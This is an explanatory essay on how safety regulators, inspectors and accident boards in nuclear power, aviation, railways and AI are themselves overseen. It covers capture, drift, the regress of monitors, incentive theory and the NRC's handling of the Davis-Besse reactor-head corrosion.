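# Who oversees safety regulators and inspectors in nuclear power, aviation, railways and AI

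## Regulators, inspectors and accident boards, and why checking them raises a regress

Safety regulators, inspectors and accident boards watch over dangerous industries such as nuclear power, aviation and railways on the public's behalf. A regulator is a public body that sets safety rules, grants licences and enforces them. An inspector acts for the regulator, checking whether an operator (the company that runs the plant, airline or railway line) follows the rules. An accident board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot regulate or punish anyone. All three are monitors, meaning people, bodies or systems whose task is to detect another's failures. Monitors also include automated oversight systems, which are software, often an AI model, that inspects or judges the behaviour of people, machines or other AI systems. Monitors can fail just as operators can, which raises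 the question of who should watch them.

Oversight of a nuclear plant starts with the operator. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Improving Nuclear Regulation* (2011), a collection of guidance by senior regulators for their colleagues, the operator is responsible for running the plant safely, and the regulator oversees the operator to give assurance that it does. One booklet in the collection is entirely about how a regulator should review the operator's self-assessments, so much of an inspector's work is reviewing checks that others have already done.

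Inspectors work for the regulator, but other officials there decide what follows from their reports. An inspector has to return to the same site next month and get answers from the same people, so it helps if she does not have to bargain with them over the fine. Officials at headquarters can also compare reports and notice that one inspector never finds anything. Accident boards are separate from the regulator because an accident may have been caused by a rule the regulator wrote badly or an inspection its staff skipped, and a regulator that investigated such an accident would be judging itself. Boards also have no power to punish, so a pilot or a signaller has less to fear from telling investigators the truth than if they could take away a licence. However, a board can only make recommendations, and the regulator it criticises may decline to act.

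### Three ways to fail

An imaginary country with many ski resorts can illustrate capture, drift and collective disagreement. Its cable-car regulator sends inspectors to examine the steel ropes, whose individual wires break as they age.

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve those it regulates instead of the public. In the ski country, the large lift companies want to keep old ropes running for longer. Their association pays for a study, invites the regulator's director to its conferences, and hints that he could become its secretary-general next year. It gets a rule that allows more broken wires per metre without anyone paying a bribe.

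Drift is a gradual loosening of standards or attention that no one decided on. Suppose a rule requires a rope test every month. One February, storms close the roads, the inspector arrives two weeks late, and the rope is fine. The following winter, the office is short of staff and six weeks becomes the usual interval. A few years later, a new inspector learns from her colleagues to test the rope once a quarter, though the rule still requires monthly tests.

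Collective disagreement occurs when inspectors, experts or whole agencies judge the same evidence differently. For example, two inspectors might read the same magnetic trace of a lift's rope. One counts four broken wires and passes it, while the other counts nine and would close the lift. Both are honest and careful, but whether the lift runs depends on which of them is on duty.

### What it takes to notice each

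Regulatory capture leaves evidence of contact and intent, though writers on the subject have often accepted weaker evidence. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Its evidence concerned markets more than safety. Stigler found, for instance, that American states in the early 1930s set tighter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short, because trucks threatened the railways most there. Fifty years later, even an admiring appraisal in the online magazine ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

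Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much stricter proof. Anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could refute, and show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry. They should also show that the industry intended the move and did enough to explain an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry gained is not enough, because it can also gain from drift, coincidence or mistakes. A famous letter from 1892 proves little by this standard. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new federal railway commission alone, since it would come to see things the railways' way as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter records a prediction and does not establish what the commission went on to do.

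Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still benefits from regulation, but less than it should. Under strong capture, it would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime. To define "the public interest", Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket reading the statute and asking whether policy has moved from what the legislature intended toward what the industry wants. An investigator of capture therefore has fairly definite things to collect: the statute, the rule before and after, the calendar of meetings, the funding of studies, and the later careers of officials. Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring proof of intent will lead them to miss some cases. That is reasonable for a scholar, but someone deciding whether to trust a rope inspection might want to act on weaker evidence.

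An investigator who checked the quarterly rope tests against the same list would find nothing, since there was no meeting, no favour and no purpose. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had a similar experience when she studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she expected a typical case of misconduct by calculating managers, but found in the archives that NASA had a clear decision procedure and had consistently followed it. Engineers knew that hot gas could get past the rubber seals of the booster rockets. They made repairs, the shuttle kept coming back, and the agency came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

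Much enforcement relies on the threat of penalties. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan argues that penalties no longer deter a deviation once it has become normal, because people do not weigh the penalty for something they do not see as an offence. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which contained evidence that costs and benefits had been carefully weighed. The sample is small, and Vaughan allows that deliberate calculation may explain many other violations, but the review is relevant to regulators because they are public bodies themselves.

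In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a mechanism by which work becomes less safe. He pictured work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, an unbearable workload, and the limit of safe performance. Managers push away from bankruptcy by saving money, and staff push away from overload by saving effort. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and under both pressures these tend to carry the work toward the limit of safe performance. Having several layers of protection makes this drift harder to see. When one layer fails, the others still prevent an accident, so nobody has a reason to restore it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later turned this account into a computer simulation that reproduced the drift. The result suggests that Rasmussen's reasoning is coherent, but because the simulation was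 based on his description, it isn't independent evidence about real organisations.

In Rasmussen's hierarchy, regulators sit between the legislature and the company, and they face the same pressures. His analysis of tanker and ferry accidents found that competition in a depressed shipping market had neutralised both the insurers and the national administrations meant to hold shipowners to a standard. To find drift in a regulator, someone must therefore compare what its staff do with what the written standard requires, over years, and that person must not have learned the job from the people under examination. Rasmussen's remedy was to make the limits of safe operation explicit and visible to those who work near them.

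Giving both inspectors the same rope would reveal that they read one trace differently, which a search for favours or a comparison over time would not. In a back-check, a second inspector repeats an inspection, usually for a random sample of sites, to test the first inspector's report. If one counts four broken wires and the other nine, the back-check shows that they disagree but not which count is right. A known-answer test can settle that because the tester has planted a fault, for example by cutting seven wires in a length of rope, and checks whether the monitor reports it.

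Unlike capture and drift, disagreement may be healthy. According to *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024), NASA deliberately drew its working groups from different engineering specialities so that their views would clash. The groups routinely disagreed about risk and used quantitative data to settle their differences, because a launch required consensus. Before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned against flying in the cold, but according to Columbia Magazine they lacked the data to persuade the managers. A group that accepts only quantitative evidence will tend to dismiss concerns about conditions that nobody has yet measured. Some agencies therefore have a dissent channel, a formal procedure for staff to record and escalate their disagreement with a decision. Later readers of the file can then see that someone objected, whatever the outcome.

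### The regress

Whoever compares the records, repeats the inspections or hears the dissent is also a monitor. The official who audits the cable-car regulator for capture may hope for a post there. The back-checkers may get used to quarterly tests. Two auditors may read the same file differently. If we watch the regulator because it might fail, we have an equally good reason to watch the auditor, and then whoever watches the auditor. This is the regress of monitors, in which each monitor seems to need another, without end. The problem goes back to the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who will guard the guards. The economist Leonid Hurwicz added in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007) that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

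Governments do add layers of oversight in practice. In the United States, an inspector general audits and investigates the agency it belongs to. In peer review, staff from a regulator's or board's counterparts, often abroad, come to examine it. Each layer costs money and tends to be further from the thing that can break. An inspector handles the rope, her superiors read her report, and an auditor reads the file where they put it. Rasmussen observed that no control system performs better than its measurement channel. If every layer depends on the inspector's count, a mistake in the count passes through all of them. This is called correlated error, the tendency of two monitors to miss the same things.

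### What "independent" can mean

Legislators usually respond by demanding that the next monitor be independent. They may mean any of five things by "independent", and a body can be independent in one sense but not the others.

Independence from industry means that the monitor's leaders and staff have no stake in the companies concerned and expect no job from them. Independence from ministers means that no politician can order it to grant a licence or withhold a report. Independence in budget means that nobody the monitor might embarrass decides how much it can spend. Independence in appointment and removal usually means fixed terms and dismissal only for causes listed in law. Independence in sources of information means that the monitor has its own measurements and experts, so it need not rely on what it is told by the body it is watching.

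If the cable-car regulator is funded by fees from the lifts, no finance minister can cut off its funding, but it loses income whenever it closes a lift. If taxes fund it instead, it depends on the minister rather than the companies. An accident board can have members whom no minister may dismiss, but a budget that the minister sets every year. An inspector general may have no tie to the industry but still work inside the agency under audit and rely on documents that the agency's staff selected.

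Some of these forms of independence conflict. If the ski country bars anyone who has ever worked for a lift company from joining the regulator, it closes off one route to capture, but the regulator may then have no one who can read a rope trace. It would have to rely on the companies' readings, and so lose its independence in information by protecting its independence from industry. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists adequate competence among the marks of an effective regulator, and in a small industry most of the competent people have worked for an operator. Independence in information is also the hardest form for outsiders to verify. Anyone can look up in a statute who appoints the head of an agency and who pays for it, but finding out whose measurements its decisions rest on requires reading the files.

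### Where a chain might stop

Since no country employs an endless series of monitors, every actual chain stops somewhere. The candidates are these:

- An elected authority. A parliament or a minister can replace the people at the head of a regulator, and voters can replace the parliament. Hurwicz places citizens in this position, above all other guardians.
- Peers in a circle. One regulator examines a second, the second examines a third, and the third examines the first, so that everyone has a monitor and nobody sits at the top. Peer review between countries can take this shape.
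- Outsiders with no standing duty to monitor. A whistleblower inside the operator or the regulator goes public, a court hears a case that someone has brought, or a newspaper prints what a source has told it.
- Tests with known answers. Here the chain ends in a fact and not in a further judgement: the tester cut seven wires, and the inspector either reports them or does not.
- The accident itself. The rope parts on a day when every signature was in order, and the failure is plain to people who had never heard of the regulator.

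## Can a chain of monitors hold? What the theory shows

Economists treat the regress of monitors as a problem of incentives. They ask whether any scheme of rewards and fines could get people who care only about their own pay and effort to check honestly. Most inspectors have better motives, but a scheme that works on selfish people does not depend on anyone's good character. The theory applies mainly to capture. It is less useful for understanding drift, which penalties do little to deter.

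### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz begins by noting that rules do not enforce themselves. A player who cannot gain by switching to another legal move may still gain from an illegal one, such as taking a bribe. Enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones, both for the guardians and for the people they guard.

Hurwicz suggested that three guards might be enough. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, which closes the circle. He said the circle succeeds if "watching" means succeeding in making the other person truthful, but this assumes most of what a sceptic would want him to prove.

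The economist Bruno Strulovici objects to the circle in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (2021) because each guard has indirect control over his own guard. Suppose guard 2 catches guard 1 stealing. Guard 1 checks guard 3, who checks guard 2, so guard 1 can offer to overlook guard 3's lapses if guard 3 makes trouble for guard 2. It is easier for all three to report nothing. Strulovici's *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (2020) raises a more basic problem. Guard 1 has to check how guard 3 checked how guard 2 checked guard 1, and so on around the circle, so three people have infinitely many tasks.

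Besides the circle, Hurwicz relied on intervenors, people he believed had ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough standing to restrain others. He also gave an example that doesn't depend on intervenors. Members of an agency were taking bribes and passing a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials set up a sting and prosecuted the agency's corrupt members. The officials were not elected, but the case advanced their careers and protected them from blame. In Hurwicz's account, self-interest was enough to stop the corruption because the officials gained more by exposing it than by joining in.

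### Planting the fault

The people who run a sting know in advance what an honest report would contain. Rahman (2010) designs a contract that uses this advantage in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, published in the American Economic Review in 2012. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills, but she is too busy to check his work. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If she pays a bonus for finding none, he will report none without counting. With a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

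In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till herself. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob cannot tell which kind of night it is without counting the money.

A simplified version shows what this costs. Suppose the director of the cable-car regulator secretly tells a lift crew to skip the weekly greasing of a rope with probability s, which is at most one half. At all other times the crew greases it. An inspection costs the inspector c in time and effort, and a correct report earns her w. If she inspects, she is always right and keeps w − c. If she stays at home and writes "greased", she is right with probability 1 − s and expects (1 − s)w. Inspecting is at least as good as guessing if

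w − c ≥ (1 − s)w, which simplifies to w ≥ c/s.

If the director plants a skipped greasing in 10% of weeks, a correct report has to earn at least 10c, and at 1% it has to earn at least 100c. When tests are rarer, a guess made without inspecting is less likely to be wrong, so the regulator must pay more for each correct report to make inspection worthwhile.

Rahman's own contract costs less on average. In it, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson each value their effort at one unit of money. The principal, economists' term for the person they work for, tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. Robinson earns 1/μ for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting shirking. If the principal plants shirking 10% of the time, these payments are about 1.11 and 10. Robinson then earns 2 on average, whereas the simplified scheme would pay him 10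 every time, because he receives the large sum only when he catches planted shirking. But that sum still grows without limit as planted shirking becomes rarer, and Rahman accepts that real payments may be capped. A regulator that pays civil-service salaries would therefore have to test often.

Each planted failure also leaves some work undone. Rahman points out that the principal could instead ask Friday to do something harmless, such as change the colour of his socks, and have Robinson report that. Safety regulators have a stronger reason to look for harmless substitutes, because cutting wires in a rope that carries passengers would put them in danger. One of Rahman's examples is the US Transportation Security Administration, which superimposes images of bombs on the screens of its airport baggage inspectors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress,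 has run covert operations to expose weaknesses at several agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Rahman also answers the regress itself. If the inspector finds a lazier way of working that no test could tell apart from a proper inspection, her reports still track the greasing exactly as well as before. The lazy method is therefore adequate monitoring, and the principal only has to deter shortcuts that would show up in the reports. This argument covers only the faults that someone can plant. A director who plants only skipped greasings learns nothing about whether the inspector also looks at the brakes.

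The contract's main weakness is collusion. Friday could tell Robinson what instruction he received, and both could then avoid effort. Rahman concedes that with only these two people, no payment scheme can prevent Robinson from buying the information, though adding a second worker makes a collusion-proof scheme possible. Strulovici considers the approach well suited to repeated tasks such as airport security, provided that faking a violation does little harm and the principal keeps to the announced terms and does not collude with the people being tested. The regress is shorter but remains, because someone has to hold the list of planted faults, and an inspector who gets a copy will pass every test.

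### Why a longer chain does not help

Strulovici's 2021 theorem concerns a chain in which neighbours can make deals. In his game, the first person, say an operator, decides whether to commit an offence such as falsifying a rope record. An inspector can spend c to investigate, and if the operator is guilty she finds proof with probability λ. She then either announces that she found nothing, which ends the game, or accuses him. If she accuses him, an auditor decides whether to investigate if she had proof. If the auditor accuses her of inventing the charge, a second auditor examines his claim, and so on without a fixed end. Each accuser receives a reward, and each person accused pays a fine. Everyone cares only about money and effort.

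Suppose the auditor has discovered that the inspector made up her charge. She faces a fine of 50, and he would receive a reward of 30 for exposing her. She can offer him 40 to keep quiet, which leaves both of them better off. The auditor will report what he found only if his reward is at least as large as her fine. Strulovici's condition is slightly stricter:

Rₙ ≥ Pₙ₋₁ + αₙ₊₁Pₙ

Here Rₙ is the reward of monitor n, Pₙ₋₁ is the fine on the person he exposes, and the last term is the fine he can expect from a false accusation by the next monitor. When the condition fails, monitors sell every true discovery, so any accusation that reaches the public is false.

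Large rewards also tempt monitors to accuse without looking. The only deterrent is the fine a monitor will pay if the next monitor accuses her. Suppose she would receive 50 for an accusation, and the next monitor would accuse a liar with probability 0.8. Her fine must be at least 50/0.8, or 62.5. The next monitor's reward must also be at least 62.5, or she could bribe him to stay silent. He too could accuse blindly, so his fine must be at least 78.1, which is also the minimum reward for the monitor after him. The next two steps require 97.7 and 122.1. If the state can pay no more than 100, the scheme fails at the second of these steps.

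A designer might try to slow this growth by making it almost certain that liars get accused. Since an investigation can fail, the next monitor would have to accuse nearly everyone, guilty or not. Honest monitors would then pay the fine almost as often as liars and would have no reason to spend c on an investigation. Strulovici shows that the next monitor must investigate and report truthfully with a probability of at least c/R, where R is the cap on rewards. This sets a minimum rate of growth. From one round to the next, rewards must be multiplied by at least

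G = 1/(λc/R + 1 − c/R).

With λ = 0.5, c = 1 and R = 100, the denominator is 0.005 + 0.99 = 0.995, so G is about 1.005. Rewards that start at 1 pass the cap after about 919 rounds, which is the slowest case the formula allows. If each monitor investigates honestly half the time and accuses blindly the other half, G is 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and rewards pass the cap in round 17.

No government will ever appoint 919 successive auditors, but a failure that far along the chain still matters because the monitors reason backwards from it. Once a monitor's report no longer depends on the facts, the monitor before him gets the same reward whether or not he was honest, so he has no reason to investigate. The same then applies to each earlier monitor and eventually to the inspector. The theorem shows that if rewards have any upper limit and λ is below 1, nobody in the chain ever investigates truthfully.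 Raising the limit lengthens the theoretical chain but does not change the outcome.

If λ equals 1, an honest investigation always exposes a liar, so G is also 1 and rewards don't need to grow, but safety inspectors rarely have instruments that reliable.

The basic game fits safety work poorly in one respect, because a monitor who reports finding nothing faces no further check, while a regulator usually has more to fear from a false all-clear than from a false alarm. Strulovici sketches an extension in which later monitors investigate both kinds of report. Punishments still grow without limit if the chance of exposing a false accusation and the chance of exposing a false all-clear add up to less than 1. If each chance were 0.6, the proof would no longer apply. Ordinary rewards might still not suffice in that case, but the result makes accurate re-inspection more valuable than another layer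 of review.

### Honest monitors and difficult deals

The theorem assumes that no monitor is honest for honesty's sake and that any two neighbours in the chain can make a deal that benefits both. Either assumption can fail in real agencies. Strulovici regards such impossibility results as a reference point and does not claim that monitoring fails in practice.

A single honest monitor can keep all the monitors before her honest. If the others know that she will investigate and tell the truth, the regulator can compare their reports with hers and pay them accordingly. Strulovici notes that if she is honest only with probability p, the regulator can still use her report to discipline earlier monitors, as long as their rewards and punishments are of the order of 1/p. At p = 0.1, they would need to be roughly ten times as large as if she were certain to be honest.

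A monitor's reputation matters as much as her character. If everyone thinks an honest monitor is corrupt, she can't keep earlier monitors truthful, because nobody will treat her report as a standard. A corrupt monitor with a good reputation can keep them truthful until someone finds her out. Scandals therefore do damage beyond the office where they occur, since they weaken the belief that kept other people careful. On this argument, selection and professional oaths also have a practical function that an economist might overlook.

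Whether monitors can make deals depends on how they meet and what they examine. In Strulovici's chain, each monitor investigates the previous one, who can therefore offer a bribe. In the 2020 paper, each investigator examines the original question and is paid according to whether later findings support hers. Strulovici shows that selfish investigators can learn the truth this way if the evidence does not run out. A mathematical proof can be checked any number of times, but a doping sample gets used up. The laboratory that tests the last sample can report anything without being contradicted, and the laboratory that tested the first one, knowing this, has no reason to be careful either. For the cable-car regulator, this favours a back-check of the rope over an audit of the inspector's file, at least for measurements that leave the rope intact. A test that involves cutting out a piece and pulling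 it apart cannot be repeated on the same piece.

A corrupt official can silence a monitor with threats instead of bribes, and secrecy about whether she complained helps protect her. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a principal who relies on a monitor's reports while the official threatens to punish her for speaking. If the principal intervenes only after complaints, the official can infer from any intervention that she complained. The principal should therefore sometimes act on clean reports too, and perhaps leave some complaints without action. A regulator might, for example, open an inquiry after 30% of complaints and 10% of clean reports. The official then cannot be sure what prompted an inquiry, and a threat to retaliate after every one becomes harder to carry out. Once complaints start to arrive, the regulator can raise the rates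 to 90% and 30%. The ratio stays the same, so an inquiry reveals no more than before about whether the monitor complained.

The drawback is that honest operators face inquiries they did nothing to deserve. A lack of reports, though, is hard to interpret. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite eBay's early feedback system, where 99.1% of ratings were positive, which they attribute to buyers and sellers fearing retaliation. Inspectors who never report a problem to their regulator might fear it too.

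### Two monitors who miss the same things

Another response is to put two monitors side by side. Strulovici observes that this may make collusion harder, but someone then has to decide what to do when the two disagree. If their pay depends on matching each other, they may also agree on an answer in advance. Even honest monitors who make no such agreement can fail together if their errors are correlated.

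Suppose each of two inspectors misses a share p of faulty ropes. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same rope with probability p². If the misses have correlation r, the probability rises by the covariance of the two, which is rp(1 − p):

probability that both miss = p² + rp(1 − p).

For two inspectors who each miss 10% of faulty ropes, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation r | Both miss the fault | Exactly one finds it |
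|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 13.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The second inspector catches nine out of ten faults that the first one missed if there is no correlation, but fewer than half of them at r = 0.5. A much worse inspector, who misses half of all faults but does so independently of the first, could be more useful because she would bring the joint miss rate down to 5%. When a regulator chooses a second monitor, a different method or training can therefore matter more than a better individual record.

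The right-hand column shows why frequent agreement between monitors can be misleading. As correlation rises, the inspectors disagree less, so their work looks more reliable even though more faults get past both. A known-answer test can reveal faults that both inspectors missed, whereas a back-check reveals only their disagreements. The formula applies equally to two AI models that check the same output, and shared training data is an obvious possible source of correlation between them.

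Correlation also weakens long chains. An auditor who reads only the inspector's figures will miss every fault she failed to record, however honest or well paid he is, so r is effectively 1 for those faults.

### Overlapping guardians

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite rejects a hierarchy of guardians. If the person at the top is corrupt, everyone below loses the protection the hierarchy was supposed to provide, and adding another level only moves the weak point up a level. He would arrange the guardians in a circle where each guards all the others.

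In Hurwicz's circle, each guard has only one watcher, but monitors can also all watch one another. With five bodies, such as a regulator, an accident board, a parliamentary committee, a trade union and a newspaper, this raises the number of watching relationships from five to twenty. A body that wants to hide a lapse then has to win over four others instead of one. Bribing that many is expensive, and bribes or threats are hard to keep secret. The bodies also have different sources of information, so their errors should be less correlated.

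*Guarding the guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2017) reaches a related conclusion about governments, which have nobody above them. In its model, rulers can commit themselves to respecting other people's rights only if they share power more widely than they would later like, because more people then benefit from the existing order and want to defend it. The model is about rebellion rather than inspection, but in both settings several people with a stake in the rules are needed to restrain someone whom no superior can discipline.

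Overlap also has drawbacks. Each of the five bodies may assume that another has looked at the rope. If all five rely on the inspector's count, the twenty relationships depend on a single measurement. The advantage of Braithwaite's circle therefore depends on whether its members check the rope themselves, which an organisation chart does not show.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

A legislature that oversees dozens of agencies cannot watch them all closely. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a much-cited article on the US Congress, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, the legislature examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and acts when they do. They argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms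 because other people do most of the work of finding problems, and that apparent neglect could therefore be an effective way to keep control with little effort.

Besides relying on alarms, congressional committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, often after an interest group has complained (MacDonald and McGrath 2016). *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

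How well an alarm works depends on who can raise it. Cameron and Gordon (2021) review later work on this problem in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*. The economist Canice Prendergast showed that an agency's clients complain when it wrongly refuses them something but keep quiet when it wrongly grants it. This bias is dangerous in safety regulation. A ski lift company will protest if an inspector closes a sound lift, but it has no reason to report an inspector who passes a bad rope. Skiers would want to know, but they cannot see inside the rope. A legislature that listens only to complaints will therefore hear that its inspectors are too strict, and its response could move the regulator toward capture.

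Too many alarms are also a problem. Cameron and Gordon describe work on American courts by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, who found that a dissenting judge with extreme views may call for review so often that the higher court stops listening. Cameron and Gordon themselves analyze elections, and conclude that a challenger's warning informs voters only if voters can check it with almost no effort, because otherwise the incumbent can dismiss it as fake. A whistleblower is therefore much more persuasive with a photograph of the rope than with only a suspicion.

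Letting outsiders raise the alarm can also change how officials work. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles Police Department as its example, argues that external monitoring makes officials worry too much about being investigated, while internal overseers tend to be biased against the public. A lift inspector may avoid hard cases for fear of complaints from lift companies, or close safe lifts for fear of being blamed for an accident.

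Alarms suit failures that hurt someone who can recognise and prove the harm, but drift usually hurts nobody for years. When the interval between rope tests grew from a month to a quarter, the lifts kept running, the companies saved money, and the inspectors had less to do, so nobody had reason to complain. Finding that kind of failure would take a patrol, in which someone picks a lift at random and retests its rope against the written rule.

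## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, from Davis-Besse to the reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants and does much of its work by inspecting them. It stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating site and sends in specialists from its regional offices. Five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, run the agency. Several bodies oversee the NRC, and two episodes tested how much they can do. In 2002, workers at a plant in Ohio found a hole in a reactor that NRC inspectors had overlooked. In 2025, the president ordered the NRC to reform, and it then cut its inspections and narrowed the work of one of the bodies that oversee it.

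### What the commission's watchers can compel

The NRC's inspector general audits and investigates the agency and comments on its draft rules. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2025 to March 2026, the office neither approves nor blocks rules. If the office and the NRC's managers cannot agree on how to correct a problem found in an audit, the dispute can go to the NRC's chairman, so the head of the audited agency may decide the matter. The inspector general's leverage comes from publishing his findings and from his duty to keep Congress informed of them.

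The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a panel of outside experts that Congress established in 1957 to advise the commissioners on reactor safety. It can recommend that they write a new rule and receive a response within 90 days, though they can refuse. The NRC now plans to abolish that power, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

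NRC employees have two formal channels for dissent. An employee who will not sign off on a document can file a non-concurrence, which records the reasons before the decision is final. An employee can also file a differing professional opinion to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. Managers must respond to both, but they don't have to change their decision.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can question staff, examine records and publish recommendations, which the NRC may refuse. Congress can change the NRC's budget and legal duties, and can call the commissioners to testify. Portuondo (2026), in *NRC members called back to Capitol Hill*, reported that all five commissioners were due before a Senate committee in May 2026, the agency's second hearing in a few weeks. Congress is the only one of these overseers that can force the NRC to change a decision, and it usually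 has to pass a law to do so.

### How inspectors overlooked a hole in a reactor

The reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in northwestern Ohio sits in a steel vessel under an 80-ton, 6-inch-thick cap called the vessel head. Tubes called nozzles pass through the head and hold the machinery that moves the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can corrode the head if a nozzle cracks and leaks.

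In August 2001, after another plant found cracked nozzles, the NRC issued a bulletin asking the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or show why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to combine it with refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the plant, but then agreed with the company on a shutdown by February 16.

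In early March, maintenance workers found a cavity in the head. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), it was the size of a pineapple and had probably been growing for several years. The acid had gone through the carbon steel and reached a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was not designed to hold pressure. The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. GAO described the cavity as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

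The resident inspectors had seen warning signs. During refuelling in 2000, one of them saw evidence of rust and boric acid on the head, and acid deposits were clogging the plant's air monitors. GAO found that the inspectors did not know what these signs could mean, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have recognised the danger. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" in the years when the corrosion was probably under way, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

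This looks more like drift than capture. The agency had known for years that nozzles could crack and that boric acid could corrode steel. It considered neither problem urgent and did not adapt its inspections to look for them. The good rating then made it less likely that anyone would discover the rating was wrong.

The NRC (2004) agreed in its reply to GAO that its oversight should have picked up some of the changes at the plant. It also argued that a regulator has to rely heavily on information from operators, which federal rules require to be complete and accurate. FirstEnergy's answers to the 2001 bulletin did not match what an NRC task force later found. The task force thought the NRC might have discovered the damage a few months earlier if the answers had been accurate. That is a fair complaint against FirstEnergy, but it accounts for only a few months of a process that took years,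 and the NRC's own inspector had seen the signs in 2000.

### Five findings and a rebuttal

In his report of December 30, 2002, the inspector general examined why the NRC's staff had let the plant run past the deadline for inspecting its nozzles, rather than the corrosion itself. He published five findings. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, answered nine days later on behalf of all the commissioners. Meserve (2003) accepted part of one finding and called the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

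The first finding was that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the delay. Meserve noted that the same report recorded the staff's unanimous agreement that running until February 16 raised no significant safety concern. He said the NRC considers cost only once it is satisfied about safety. The bulletin had also allowed operators to justify a later date, and FirstEnergy had done so. George Mulley of the inspector general's office told ENR, a construction trade magazine, that he stood by the report but that it did not accuse the staff of sacrificing public safety. The two sides were therefore closer than their language suggested, though they still disagreed about how far cost had influenced the date.

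Even if the inspector general's account is right, the episode does not meet the standard of proof for capture that Carpenter and Moss proposed. Reducing unnecessary burdens on operators was one of the NRC's official goals, and the inspector general did not allege in any of the five findings that the industry had set out to change the agency's policy.

The second finding concerned the deadline. The staff had chosen December 31 to give plants five months to plan, with no scientific analysis behind the date, and they could not explain why it was any safer than January 1. Yet the director of the NRC's reactor office had said that he could not assure public safety without the inspections. Meserve replied that the inspections would happen anyway and that only the date was in question. He was right, but almost any deadline is hard to defend against a request for one more day. If an agency grants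 every extra day that it cannot prove is dangerous, its deadlines will keep slipping.

According to the third finding, the NRC had informally begun to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, although its official standard required only that it lack reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Meserve said the report gave no basis for this finding. He said the staff would have needed to establish that there was a leak to order a shutdown for breach of the plant's licence conditions, but the draft order rested on different grounds. GAO later reached much the same conclusion as the inspector general, and the NRC again disputed it.

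The fourth finding concerned the director of the reactor office, who told investigators that he had never intended to issue the shutdown order because he lacked a regulatory basis for it. All the responsible staff, including the agency's lawyers, had approved the order. Meserve answered that no senior official remembered the director raising such doubts, and that the NRC would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not made its case. Both accounts could be true if the director kept his doubts to himself.

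The fifth finding was that the staff had not fully understood the extra precautions FirstEnergy offered and had not documented the reasons for their decision. Meserve accepted that they should have recorded their reasons earlier and made sure both sides understood the precautions in detail. He told the agency's top manager to prevent a recurrence. But he noted that the staff had published an evaluation in December 2002, and that the misunderstanding about an additional control room operator had been brief and had not affected the risk assessment.

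Meserve's broader objection was that the inspector general had judged the staff with hindsight. The staff had predicted what kinds of cracks the nozzles might have, and the inspection confirmed their prediction. According to ENR, five of the 69 nozzles were cracked, and Meserve said that none of the cracks posed an immediate hazard. The staff had therefore assessed the nozzles well, but the greater danger was in the steel around them.

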